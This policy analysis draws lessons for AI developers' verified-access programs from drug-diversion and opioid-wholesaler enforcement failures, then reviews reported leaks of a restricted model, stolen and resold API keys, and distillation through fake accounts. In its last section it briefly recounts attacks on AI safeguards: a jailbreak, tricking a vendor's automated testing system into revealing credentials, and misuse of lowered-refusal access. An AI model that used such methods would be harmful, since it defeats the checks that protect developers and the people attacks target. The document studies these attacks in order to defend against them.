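The average of these durations shouldn't be treated as typical, because a person who steals for years has more chances to get caught than one who steals for a month and stops. Suppose 50 insiders each steal for one month, another 50 would each continue for five years unless caught, and every active thief has a 2% chance of getting caught each month. On average, one short-term thief and 35 long-term thieves would be caught. Long-term thieves would then make up 97% of the known cases despite being half of the thieves, and 64 of the 100 thieves would leave no record.

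The records also overrepresent drug diversion that causes visible harm. Hepatitis C infections leave distinctive genetic evidence that can link patients to one staff member. *Bacterial Outbreak Investigations Associated with Drug Diversion by U.S. Healthcare Personnel, 1990-2023* (Pierce, Vazquez Deida and colleagues, 2025) points out that bacterial infections have many possible causes in a hospital, so investigators may not recognize that drug theft caused an outbreak. Diversion that causes no infection is even less likely to appear in the records.

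Tests of detection methods have the same bias. The hospitals in the software study had already caught all 22 nurses through monthly reports, discrepancy checks and tips from colleagues. Finding the same people sooner is useful, but it provides no evidence about thieves those methods missed. Knight and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 140 facilities in which 65% of respondents believed that most diversion goes undetected. This is an opinion, but the respondents know how their hospitals look for theft.

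Case records therefore cannot show what share of credential holders divert drugs, or whether insiders outnumber identity thieves. They are better evidence of how controls fail. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a person with a valid certificate can keep working after repeated dismissals, even if the records omit other cases.

### Dismissals that nobody shares

AI access programs could easily repeat the failure that kept Kwiatkowski employed. Suppose a security firm fires a tester for using a model variant with lowered refusals against a company that never agreed to a test. The firm removes the tester's login but tells the next employer only the dates of employment when asked for a reference. If that employer already has Anthropic's Red Team Access and hires the tester into its approved team, an administrator can add the account without a new application. Anthropic may never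 learn why the tester left the previous job.

Developers could require customers to report any user they remove for misuse, and could check new users against those reports. The requirement would have to be explicit, since Maryland's legal protection for honest references achieved little when employers did not know about it. It should also cover contractors and the agencies that supply them, because a contractor was involved in the unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in 2026.

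Developers would then have to decide how much evidence they need to act on a report. Customers might make false accusations, or report a former employee out of spite. But having special access suspended usually harms a person much less than losing a professional certificate, because they can still use the public model. A developer can therefore justify a temporary suspension on weaker evidence than a licensing board would need, as long as the person has a chance to respond. This argument would be somewhat weaker if security employers began to require such access.

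Sharing reports between developers would be harder, because the Frontier Model Forum's exchange has no register of users. A tester who loses access to Claude could therefore apply to OpenAI with the same certificates.

### Checks that are never repeated, or repeat the same questions

Users can keep their approval after the facts that justified it have changed. Anthropic moved Project Glasswing members to its top tier without a new review, and OpenAI relies on customers to report changes. Both arrangements save work for trusted organizations, but neither is likely to reveal that an approved employee has started working for someone else on the side.

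More frequent checks would help only if they looked at something new. Kwiatkowski's name, training and certificate would have passed inspection every year. Maryland did ask him about dismissals a second time, and he gave the same false answer. A useful renewal would put questions to someone other than the applicant, for instance by asking an employer whether the person still works there, or a client whether it still authorizes the testing.

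Someone also has to follow up on doubts that arise after approval. An audit by the Maryland Department of Legislative Services found 259 people who may have used fraudulent credentials to get nursing licenses. The state nursing board could not document that it had investigated them and taken appropriate action, and at least 131 of them were working in Maryland medical facilities in December 2023. An AI developer that finds a fault in its identity checks also needs to recheck the people it already admitted, as OpenAI did when it withdrew approval from the affected Blue accounts.

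### A valid license treated as proof of purpose

Done Global paid clinicians to sign prescriptions without judging whether patients needed the drug, and pharmacies filled the prescriptions until they began to look at the company's business. An approved security firm could misuse AI access in a similar way by charging outsiders to submit their requests as its own work. This would breach OpenAI's contract, which bans passing through such requests, but each request would still come from a verified customer.

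Developers could ask for evidence about the specific job, such as a client's written permission for a test, before allowing the most dangerous requests. Anthropic already asks in-house red teams to confirm that they have approval for each exercise, but an applicant's word is weaker evidence than a document the developer can check with the client. Checking every job would slow down honest testers and could expose confidential contracts, so a developer might check only live attacks on other people's systems.

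A ban on a dishonest firm also has to cover the people who run it. When pharmacies blocked Done's prescriptions, its founder created a company with a different name to continue the same business. An AI developer that checks only whether a new applicant is properly registered could readmit a customer it had just removed.

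## Which signals drug enforcement relied on and why it acted late

By the mid-2000s, drug wholesalers and DEA investigators knew many of the signs of a dishonest pharmacy. In the best-documented cases, someone noticed those signs years before the supply stopped. Much of the delay came after that, when staff cleared warnings, filed them where nobody looked, or kept selling to customers they doubted.

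### The red flags

Most of the examples below come from two records. Judge Pillard (2017) reviewed the DEA's case against a wholesaler in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, examines five wholesalers that supplied West Virginia. Many of the orders in these records were for hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller like oxycodone.

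| Signal | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders far above the customer's own history | Tug Valley Pharmacy's hydrocodone purchases from one wholesaler rose from 19,100 to 224,400 doses within five months of 2007 | A nearby pharmacy closed |
| Orders far above those of similar customers | One pharmacy in Kermit received over 13 million opioid doses in seven years, while four Rite Aid stores nearby each received under 2.7 million in eleven | The pharmacy serves a pain clinic |
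| High share of controlled drugs | Controlled drugs made up 60% to 80% of sales at Tru-Valu Drugs | The pharmacy specializes in hospice patients |
| Cash payment | Customers of The Drug Shoppe paid cash for 85% of controlled prescriptions | Patients lack insurance |
| Distance traveled | Westside Pharmacy filled prescriptions from a doctor an 11½-hour round trip away | Rural areas have few specialists |
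| Very few prescribers | Two doctors wrote 87% of the hydrocodone prescriptions that Tug Valley filled | The town has few doctors |
| Dangerous combinations | Patients receive an opioid, a sedative and a muscle relaxant together | A patient has several conditions |
| Loss reports | A pharmacy often reports drugs as stolen or lost in transit | Careful pharmacies report more |
| Tips | Two pharmacists refused to fill a certain doctor's prescriptions, and a wholesaler heard about it | The pharmacists misjudged the doctor |
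| Undercover visits | Agents pose as patients and ask for opioids | The agent described the pain convincingly |

A wholesaler can calculate order size from its own sales records. To learn about cash sales, prescribers or the share of controlled drugs, it needs the pharmacy's dispensing data, and a dishonest owner may misstate those figures. In September 2008 Englewood Specialty Pharmacy told Masters that 30% of its prescriptions were for controlled drugs, but its own dispensing report showed nearly 70%.

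Prices can also be a warning sign. Masters charged Medical Plaza Pharmacy $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32. A pharmacy that loses $7 on each insured sale has little reason to keep buying unless it has other customers who pay more.

The DEA had trouble detecting dangerous drug combinations because its transaction database, ARCOS, did not cover benzodiazepines, the sedatives that dealers and users often combine with opioids. An official said the agency was "missing the cocktails", according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control* (2019).

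The DEA used loss reports mainly as a reason to look further. When a pharmacy reported frequent losses, a DEA field office could ask headquarters for the pharmacy's purchase history, according to *Drug Control* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

An undercover visit can show whether a doctor will prescribe opioids to a person with no medical need, which purchase data can't. DEA agents used such visits against Florida's pain clinics in an operation called Pill Nation. Together with a follow-up operation, it led to 118 arrests and closed at least 40 clinics. But each visit takes trained staff and tests only one clinic, so investigators need other signals to decide where to send agents.

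### How Masters' staff cleared the orders its software held

In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of filling suspicious hydrocodone orders from rogue internet pharmacies without reporting them. Masters settled in April 2009, paying $500,000 and promising to build a system that would detect such orders.

The new software added up each pharmacy's orders for each controlled drug. It set the limit at the pharmacy's highest monthly total from the previous six months and held any order that put the 30-day total above that limit. It also held orders that came more often than before or broke the pharmacy's usual pattern.

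Staff then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. They also had to obtain a list of every drug the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and check its whole file. If everything fit a legitimate business, they could ship the order. Otherwise, they had to refuse it and report it to the DEA.

Even when the software worked as designed, if staff released an order above the limit, the higher total could become the new limit. A pharmacy that went 10% over its limit every month, with staff releasing each order, would more than triple its purchases in a year. A pharmacy that had always bought too much would trigger no alarm as long as its orders stayed steady.

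In practice, staff often skipped the checks. The DEA found hundreds of occasions when Masters neither reported a held order nor took the steps needed to resolve the suspicion. Employees deleted some orders and cut others to a size that no longer triggered a hold. They justified some orders as within the limit, although the software had held them for exceeding it. They shipped others "with reservation" and kept their doubts from the DEA.

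When employees did ask questions, they tended to accept the answers. City View Pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived in them.

Cutting an order reduced the oxycodone that reached the pharmacy, but it also hid from the DEA that the pharmacy had tried to buy more. Judge Pillard called such attempts "powerful evidence" that a pharmacy is operating illegally. The DEA collects reports of these attempts from many suppliers so that it can combine them, and it loses a supplier's information when that supplier trims orders without reporting them.

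The DEA moved to revoke Masters' registration in 2013. An administrative law judge at the agency largely sided with the company. In her view, Masters had to report an order only if its staff thought diversion was likely, and she found one violation. The DEA's acting head overruled her in 2015 because suspicion requires much less evidence than a finding that diversion is likely.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the revocation in June 2017. It ruled that a wholesaler doesn't have to investigate an unusual order if it reports the order and refuses to ship it. To treat the order as ordinary, the wholesaler must investigate, verify the customer's explanation and resolve every red flag. The court also held that size, pattern and frequency are only examples of what makes an order suspicious, so a wholesaler can't ignore a pharmacy's cash sales just because its orders are a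 normal size.

### Millions of pills for small towns in West Virginia

Between 2007 and 2012, wholesalers shipped more than 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia, and 1,728 people in the state died of overdoses involving those two drugs. Some of the largest shipments went to very small towns.

| Town | Population | Opioid shipments | Doses per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
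| Kermit | 406 | Nearly 9 million in two years, to one pharmacy | About 11,000 |
| Mount Gay-Shamrock | 1,779 | Over 12 million from 2006 to 2014, to one pharmacy from two wholesalers | At least 750 |
| Williamson | 3,191 | 20.8 million in ten years | About 650 |
| Oceana | 1,394 | 4.38 million from 2009 to 2015, to one pharmacy from one wholesaler | About 450 |

The Kermit figure equals 30 pills a day for every resident, including children. Many customers came from elsewhere, but that can't fully explain the difference from nearby pharmacies, which could also serve travelers. Kermit's Sav-Rite No. 1 received more than seven times as many pills per year as the busiest of the four Rite Aid stores in the area.

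McKesson, one of the three largest US wholesalers, shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day in 2007, 36 times the threshold in McKesson's own monitoring program. Its file on the pharmacy contained a single document, in which the owner declared that he filled only legitimate prescriptions. McKesson kept shipping large quantities for five months after it told the DEA that it had reviewed all its customers under the program.

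A smaller wholesaler, H.D. Smith, also supplied Sav-Rite and reported it to the DEA in April 2008. When the company visited the pharmacy that November, the owner said he inferred that diversion from it was likely. H.D. Smith did not stop or limit its sales to him at that time.

The DEA was also slow. After a 2009 raid forced Sav-Rite No. 2 to close, the agency still let the same owner's other pharmacy, Sav-Rite No. 1, keep its registration for more than two years. Sav-Rite No. 1 received another one to two million doses in that time.

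H.D. Smith also failed to connect its own warnings. In 2008 it reported that one doctor had written about a quarter of the hydrocodone prescriptions at Sav-Rite. In November 2009 it found that the same doctor had written 51% of the hydrocodone prescriptions at Family Discount Pharmacy in Mount Gay-Shamrock. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found no sign that the company considered its earlier findings about her.

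Thresholds failed when wholesalers set them too high. In June 2008, Cardinal Health, another of the three largest wholesalers, raised the monthly hydrocodone limit for Hurley Drug Company in Williamson five times in two weeks, to 155,000 doses, about 15 times the old limit. Cardinal's files contain no explanation for any of the increases. Hurley never reached the new limit in nearly three years, so a report based on threshold breaches would have shown no problem at the pharmacy.

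Miami-Luken, the wholesaler that supplied Westside Pharmacy in Oceana, had more specific warnings. By 2011 it knew that Westside filled prescriptions from doctors hours away and that many customers paid cash. It sold the pharmacy another 3.36 million opioid doses over the next four years. In 2015 Westside promised to stop filling prescriptions from several doctors, but that October Miami-Luken discovered that the pharmacy was still filling them for two of those doctors. The next month, Miami-Luken raised Westside's oxycodone limit.

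If one wholesaler dropped a pharmacy, another could take it on. In 2015, H.D. Smith accepted Family Discount as a customer for a second time, even though the pharmacy had recently lost two suppliers. McKesson had also resumed supplying the pharmacy in 2010, after dropping it for "compliance reasons". The House Energy and Commerce Committee cautions that its case studies don't necessarily represent how these companies behaved elsewhere, but the cases do show that a wholesaler could have detailed warnings about a customer and still supply it.

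### McKesson and Cardinal settled more than once

McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to detect and report suspicious orders. It promised to do better, but investigators later found that it had not fully followed its own program, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *McKesson agrees to $150M settlement over reporting of painkiller orders*. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay $150 million, then a record penalty. The company also had to suspend sales of controlled drugs from certain distribution centers, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement for Failure to Report*.

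Between the two settlements, McKesson began sending the DEA suspicious-order reports about pharmacies in West Virginia. It sent none until August 1, 2013, then more than 10,000 by the end of 2017. The DEA served a warrant on one of McKesson's distribution centers in 2013, the year the reports began. The rise is hard to attribute to the pharmacies alone, since McKesson had already shipped some of them millions of doses.

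Cardinal's record is similar. It received its first large penalty in 2008 for failing to report hydrocodone orders from internet pharmacies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cardinal Health pays $34M settlement*. In 2012 the DEA suspended Cardinal's distribution center in Lakeland, Florida, for two years. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cardinal Health reaches $44M settlement with DOJ* reports that Cardinal admitted it had not checked some pharmacies adequately or fully complied with an earlier agreement.

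The $44 million settlement followed in December 2016 and included $10 million from Kinray, a Cardinal subsidiary in New York. Kinray admitted that it had not told the DEA about suspicious orders it received between January 2011 and May 2012, according to DEA's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces $10 Million Civil Penalty Recovery Against* (2016). The penalty came more than four years after the conduct ended.

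According to Legal Reader, a consultant warned Cardinal in 2008 that it was cutting held orders down to the threshold and shipping them without reporting them to the DEA, even when it could not clear the rest of the order. The consultant recommended canceling and reporting the whole order instead. Masters' employees were later found to be trimming orders too, so the practice was not limited to one badly run firm.

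Delayed fines can leave a seller with a reason to keep a doubtful customer. Suppose the customer brings in $200,000 of profit a year, and supplying it carries a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000 a year, so the seller still expects to profit. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large penalty may not change behavior if it is unlikely. Losing a registration can cost more, because it stops all sales of controlled drugs from that site.

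### Why the DEA did not use its data

In 2006 the DEA had two diversion investigators in West Virginia. It also had shipment records for every pharmacy there, but before 2010 it used them mainly to strengthen cases it had already opened. The 2019 and 2020 government reviews found several reasons why the agency acted late.

Because firms reported data on different schedules, staff waited for a full year's data before they compiled lists of suspicious registrants. If a problem emerged in 2018, they could not identify it until 2019.

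Suspicious-order reports were scattered. The DEA created a central database for them in 2008, but by August 2017 it contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others sent their reports to field offices, which could not find them when the DOJ Office of the Inspector General asked for them. GAO found that some offices kept the reports on paper in accordion folders.

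The reports were also hard to compare. Each wholesaler used its own criteria, and the regulation didn't require wholesalers to explain why an order was suspicious. Before 2013, Miami-Luken relied on what its chairman called "one's feeling". H.D. Smith reported individual orders in 2008 and 2009, then switched to reporting customers it had dropped or other suspicious activity. The number of its reports could therefore rise or fall without any change in diversion.

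Companies blamed the DEA for some of this confusion. Hull (2018), in *DEA Administrative Decisions*, writes that the industry still complained of unclear rules after the Masters ruling. He had represented Masters, but the government's reviewers also wanted a clearer definition. Unclear rules can explain why wholesalers used different standards, but not why Masters deleted orders that its own software had held.

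The DEA did little automated analysis. GAO found one algorithm in use, which compared each quarter's drug purchases in an area with the area's population. The DEA did much of its other analysis at the request of field offices, often to prepare for routine inspections. Those offices had to follow annual work plans that specified which kinds of registrants to inspect, and some investigators complained that this left little time for pharmacies they suspected.

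Even when investigators had a case, the DEA became less willing to use its strongest power, the immediate suspension order, which stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs without waiting for a hearing. It issued 59 of these orders in fiscal year 2011 and five in 2015. Some of the decline was expected because the large Florida operations had ended. But after a judge criticized the DEA's evidence in a 2012 case against Cardinal, the agency's lawyers asked for more proof, and investigators became reluctant to bring them cases. Prosecutors also often asked the DEA to wait while they built criminal cases.

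In the slower route, a registrant gets a hearing first. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of ten months after receiving the judge's recommendation to make a final decision, and the registrant could keep handling drugs until that decision. A doctor or pharmacy that lost its registration could apply for a new one the next day.

The agency has since fixed many of these problems. It opened a new central database for suspicious orders in October 2019, and in 2021 it introduced software to look for unusual sales patterns and increases in theft. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. These changes came roughly two decades after opioid deaths began to rise.

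Most of the industry representatives who discussed real-time reporting with GAO saw little value in it. One pharmacists' association argued that stopping a single order would rarely prevent much harm, and that "trends don't happen in a day". This argument is reasonable for pills but much weaker for an AI model, because a single answer can be enough to cause serious harm.

### Licensed doctors and official quotas

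Wholesalers argued that they did not create the demand. According to a House subcommittee chair's summary of their case (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), they said they filled orders for prescriptions that licensed doctors had written and licensed pharmacies had dispensed. The chair replied that they also had a legal duty to know their customers.

The companies have a point, because a wholesaler never meets the patient and can leave people in severe pain if it refuses too many orders. But their defense is weaker when the wholesaler has evidence about the doctors. AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest wholesalers, had a list of six "Pain Doctors" whose prescriptions Westside filled. By 2018, five of them had been convicted or indicted over their prescribing, or were under federal investigation. AmerisourceBergen couldn't have known that in 2011, but it could have asked why two of the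 doctors worked hours away from the pharmacy.

Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) reports that companies also argued they had stayed within the DEA's limits. The DEA had raised the national oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, so it is partly responsible for the size of the supply. But a wholesaler can't use a national quota to judge whether one pharmacy in Kermit needs millions of pills.

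Courts have reached different conclusions about this defense. Masters argued that the rules required it only to confirm a customer's registration and report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, but the appeals court rejected that reading of the reporting rule. That case concerned Masters's own registration, whereas plaintiffs suing for damages must also prove that the company caused the harm.

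McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen settled most state and local claims in 2022 for up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, took the same companies to trial. A federal judge ruled for the companies in July 2022, finding that doctors who prescribed in good faith had driven the volume of opioids. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back, holding that West Virginia's public nuisance law could cover such claims.

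Cases against pharmacy chains have also had mixed results. In 2021 an Ohio jury found CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable for contributing to an opioid crisis in two counties, and a judge later ordered them to pay $650.6 million. Ohio's Supreme Court undid the award in December 2024 by ruling that state product liability law barred this type of claim, but it did not decide whether the pharmacies had ignored red flags. In April 2025 Walgreens agreed to pay $350 million to settle federal allegations that it had filled millions of unlawful prescriptions while pressing its pharmacists to work quickly.

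### Missing, unread and unprofitable signals

The delays had three causes, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes enforcers had no usable signal, for example when patients shared tablets at home or when shipment records left out sedatives. Better data collection could add sedatives to the records but would not reveal the sharing.

Sometimes a signal existed but nobody read it, as with the reports in the accordion folders. More staff, a common format and better software can fix this. The DEA had no sales to lose by reading the reports, so a profit motive doesn't explain its failure to read them.

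In other cases, the people who received the signal had a financial reason to ignore it. Rochester Drug Cooperative, a New York wholesaler, is the clearest example. Prosecutors said it identified about 8,300 potentially suspicious orders between 2012 and 2016 but reported only four. Its oxycodone sales grew about ninefold, and the pay of its chief executive, Laurence Doud, more than doubled. A jury convicted Doud of drug conspiracy in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 27 months in prison. The Press Herald reported in 2019 that his case was among the first criminal prosecutions of wholesalers and their executives.

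It is often hard to tell whether a company cleared orders out of neglect or greed. Masters' employees may have done so because they had too many to check, because they wanted the sales, or both. The distinction matters because more alerts would not help when a company profits from clearing them.

### What this means for an AI developer

An AI developer is exposed to all three failures. It may get no signal when answers are copied or when misuse happens under zero data retention. It can avoid unread signals more easily than the DEA because its own logs don't arrive months late, but someone still has to decide what each warning means. Anthropic plans to send some warnings to customers, who might also fail to read them.

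The financial conflict is the hardest to remove. A developer that runs a verified access program approves the customer, earns money from the customer's use, investigates suspicious activity and decides whether to end the contract. In the drug system, wholesalers earned the money, but a separate agency could revoke their registrations. McKesson and Cardinal still repeatedly failed to report suspicious orders.

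The pressure is likely to be greatest in the upper tiers, where customers have the most dangerous access. A developer loses almost no revenue by closing one researcher's monthly account. A large security firm may have dozens of approved users and a much bigger contract for ordinary AI services, and it can threaten to take all of that business to a competitor if the developer investigates it.

Developers also have reasons to act against such customers. An attack traced to a lowered-refusal variant could bring lawsuits and new regulation that cost far more than the contract. Anthropic's bans over possible weapons work show that a developer will sometimes give up a customer on incomplete evidence. The threat of lawsuits and regulation is a weaker deterrent if the developer thinks nobody will be able to trace the attack, or if an employee's bonus depends on this year's sales and the damage would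 appear later.

The 2022 settlement with the three wholesalers bars sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders and requires the companies to pool their data in an independent clearinghouse. A developer could similarly give the final decision on suspensions to people whose pay doesn't depend on revenue. The clearinghouse would be harder to copy, for the same reasons that keep the Frontier Model Forum's exchange narrow.

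Masters' files suggest that developers should also record every warning that staff clear, along with the reason and the evidence they checked. Developers should record any decision to raise a customer's usage limit or relax its monitoring as well, because a change like the one at Hurley can stop warnings from appearing. An outside auditor could then examine a random sample of these decisions. Counting only the accounts a developer has closed would miss failures like those at Masters, where the important evidence was in the orders that staff let through.

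## What is known about leaked and resold AI access

Most known leaks of AI access involve ordinary accounts, which still have the public safeguards. The main exception involves Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that a few outsiders reportedly used for two weeks in April 2026 before the leak became public.

### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and offered it only to selected organizations, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, through Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The Next Web describes the forum as a channel on the chat service Discord whose members gather information about unreleased AI models.

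Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group had help from a member who worked for Anthropic as a contractor. This was therefore insider leakage, although none of the companies in Project Glasswing appears to have been at fault.

The leak became public because someone familiar with it spoke to Bloomberg anonymously, fearing reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic may already have suspected the leak, but the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared, 14 days after the launch.

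According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used the model for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks. This would have made the leak harder to notice, because safety classifiers flag dangerous requests and the group apparently made none. Only unusual login or account activity could have revealed the leak.

On April 22, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. In the statement, Anthropic did not confirm that the group had used the model, or say how many people were involved or when their access ended.

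David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of people in those companies probably had access. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 95%.

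The leak came from outside that group of customers. Anthropic's later limits of 25 or 75 users per organization would not have covered a contractor who had access through work for Anthropic. Any count of people who could leak a model therefore has to include the developer's staff and suppliers.

Lindner also concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" had access, China must already have had it too. The leak makes this more plausible but doesn't show that it happened. The forum had a member in a useful position, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed to find or recruit someone like that.

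### The suspected Chinese access in June

A later report of leaked access is much less certain. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it gained access, or how the White House learned of it.

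Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a different version of the same suspicion, in which the group had used a jailbreak for Fable 5 that Amazon's researchers had also found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not defeat the model's safeguards as a whole.

Of the two versions, only the one in which outsiders used Mythos involves a leak of restricted access. If they instead jailbroke Fable, a public model, stricter identity checks for Mythos would have made no difference. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. There is no public evidence for either version, so the episode can't count as a confirmed leak.

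### The trade in stolen accounts and keys

There is much more evidence about ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a criminal supply chain for access to AI models. Thieves collect API keys and session tokens, which keep users logged in. Brokers buy them and supply resellers, who offer customers cheap access and switch to another stolen key when one runs out.

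Most stolen access comes from legitimate customers who accidentally expose their keys in public code, phone apps or websites. Criminals also steal keys by breaking into companies or infecting people's computers. They can resell a stolen key or use it to run a model at the owner's expense, and any attack they carry out with it appears to come from the owner.

Some attackers used stolen keys for weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and mixed the requests in with the owners' own. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

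Anthropic's rule that verified users must replace API keys every seven days would have cut both periods short, unless the thieves could also steal the replacements. But seven days is still long enough for a serious attack. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Buyers in this market can't be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An advertisement for Mythos would therefore be little evidence of real access unless someone tested the model behind it, as Bloomberg did when it watched the Discord group's demonstration.

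None of the resale cases that Anthropic describes involved Mythos, but some could still have involved verified access. The Cyber Verification Program also lowers the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, and a stolen key generally has the same permissions as its owner. Anthropic says only that the stolen keys belonged to its customers, not whether any of those customers were verified.

Anthropic can see how people use stolen keys on its own service, but not how many other keys thieves hold or what they have stolen from customers of other developers. Its report is therefore better evidence of how the trade works than of how large it is.

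### Attempts to reach restricted models

Some criminals have looked for models that the public cannot use. Anthropic says they try to get access through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs.

The clearest case involved a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including API keys for several AI providers. A follow-on campaign used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen approaches were tried and all failed.

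This attacker was more aggressive than the Discord group but less successful. Both tried to exploit companies connected to the developer, and the Discord group probably did better because it had an insider. As far as Anthropic has reported, its own systems were not breached in either case, so the companies and contractors that work with a developer may be easier targets.

The same attacker had ways around identity checks at other online services. One was to lure people to a fake verification site that passed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the attacker took over the verified session. Better forgery detection would not have stopped this, because the documents were real.

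Other attackers would not need a false identity. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed that two companies it had broken into and extorted had paid it bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which are rewards for reporting software flaws. Public credit for finding a vulnerability can also support a testing firm's application for Red Team Access, but a bug bounty doesn't prove that its recipient is honest.

Anthropic also investigated a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations, and identified two of its members as undergraduates in computing. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. Their backgrounds resemble those of many junior penetration testers, except that they were in a location Anthropic does not serve.

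### What the banned-account figures count

Anthropic bans far more accounts than its threat reports could describe. In January 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. In July, Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

These figures cover violations of Anthropic's usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions. A student who uses Claude from a country where it is unavailable could count the same as someone who uses it to hack a bank. The totals do not separate verified users from other users, so they can't show how often verified access leaks.

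The increase is also hard to interpret. It may reflect more misuse, better detection or more users. Fraud networks can inflate the count too, because one organization may open thousands of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
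| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The last row is not an error rate, because some people who lose an account unfairly never appeal. People who run fake accounts in bulk also have little reason to appeal, and their accounts lower the share in that row.

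### Distillation through networks of fake accounts

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a common and often legitimate technique. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly, through fake accounts, to copy Claude's abilities. Between February and September 2026 it attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese AI companies. It gives figures for five of them, in which an exchange is a request and the model's answer:

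| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

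The other two companies relied partly on resellers. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them from users of other companies' apps and routing services. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own service, which offered access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the conversations for training.

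Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, and outsiders can't check its counts against its logs. But OpenAI has also drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of such attacks in 2026.

A limit on requests per account would catch only some of this activity. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Spread evenly over its 5,380 accounts, that would be fewer than six a day each, which is normal for an individual user.

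Anthropic therefore tries to trace linked accounts to the organization behind them instead of only banning them one by one. Even then, bans may not keep an organization out for long. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic can also require an identity check when an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This should make fake accounts more expensive to replace. Identity checks do less against resellers who use stolen keys, because the customer whose key was stolen may have passed every check.

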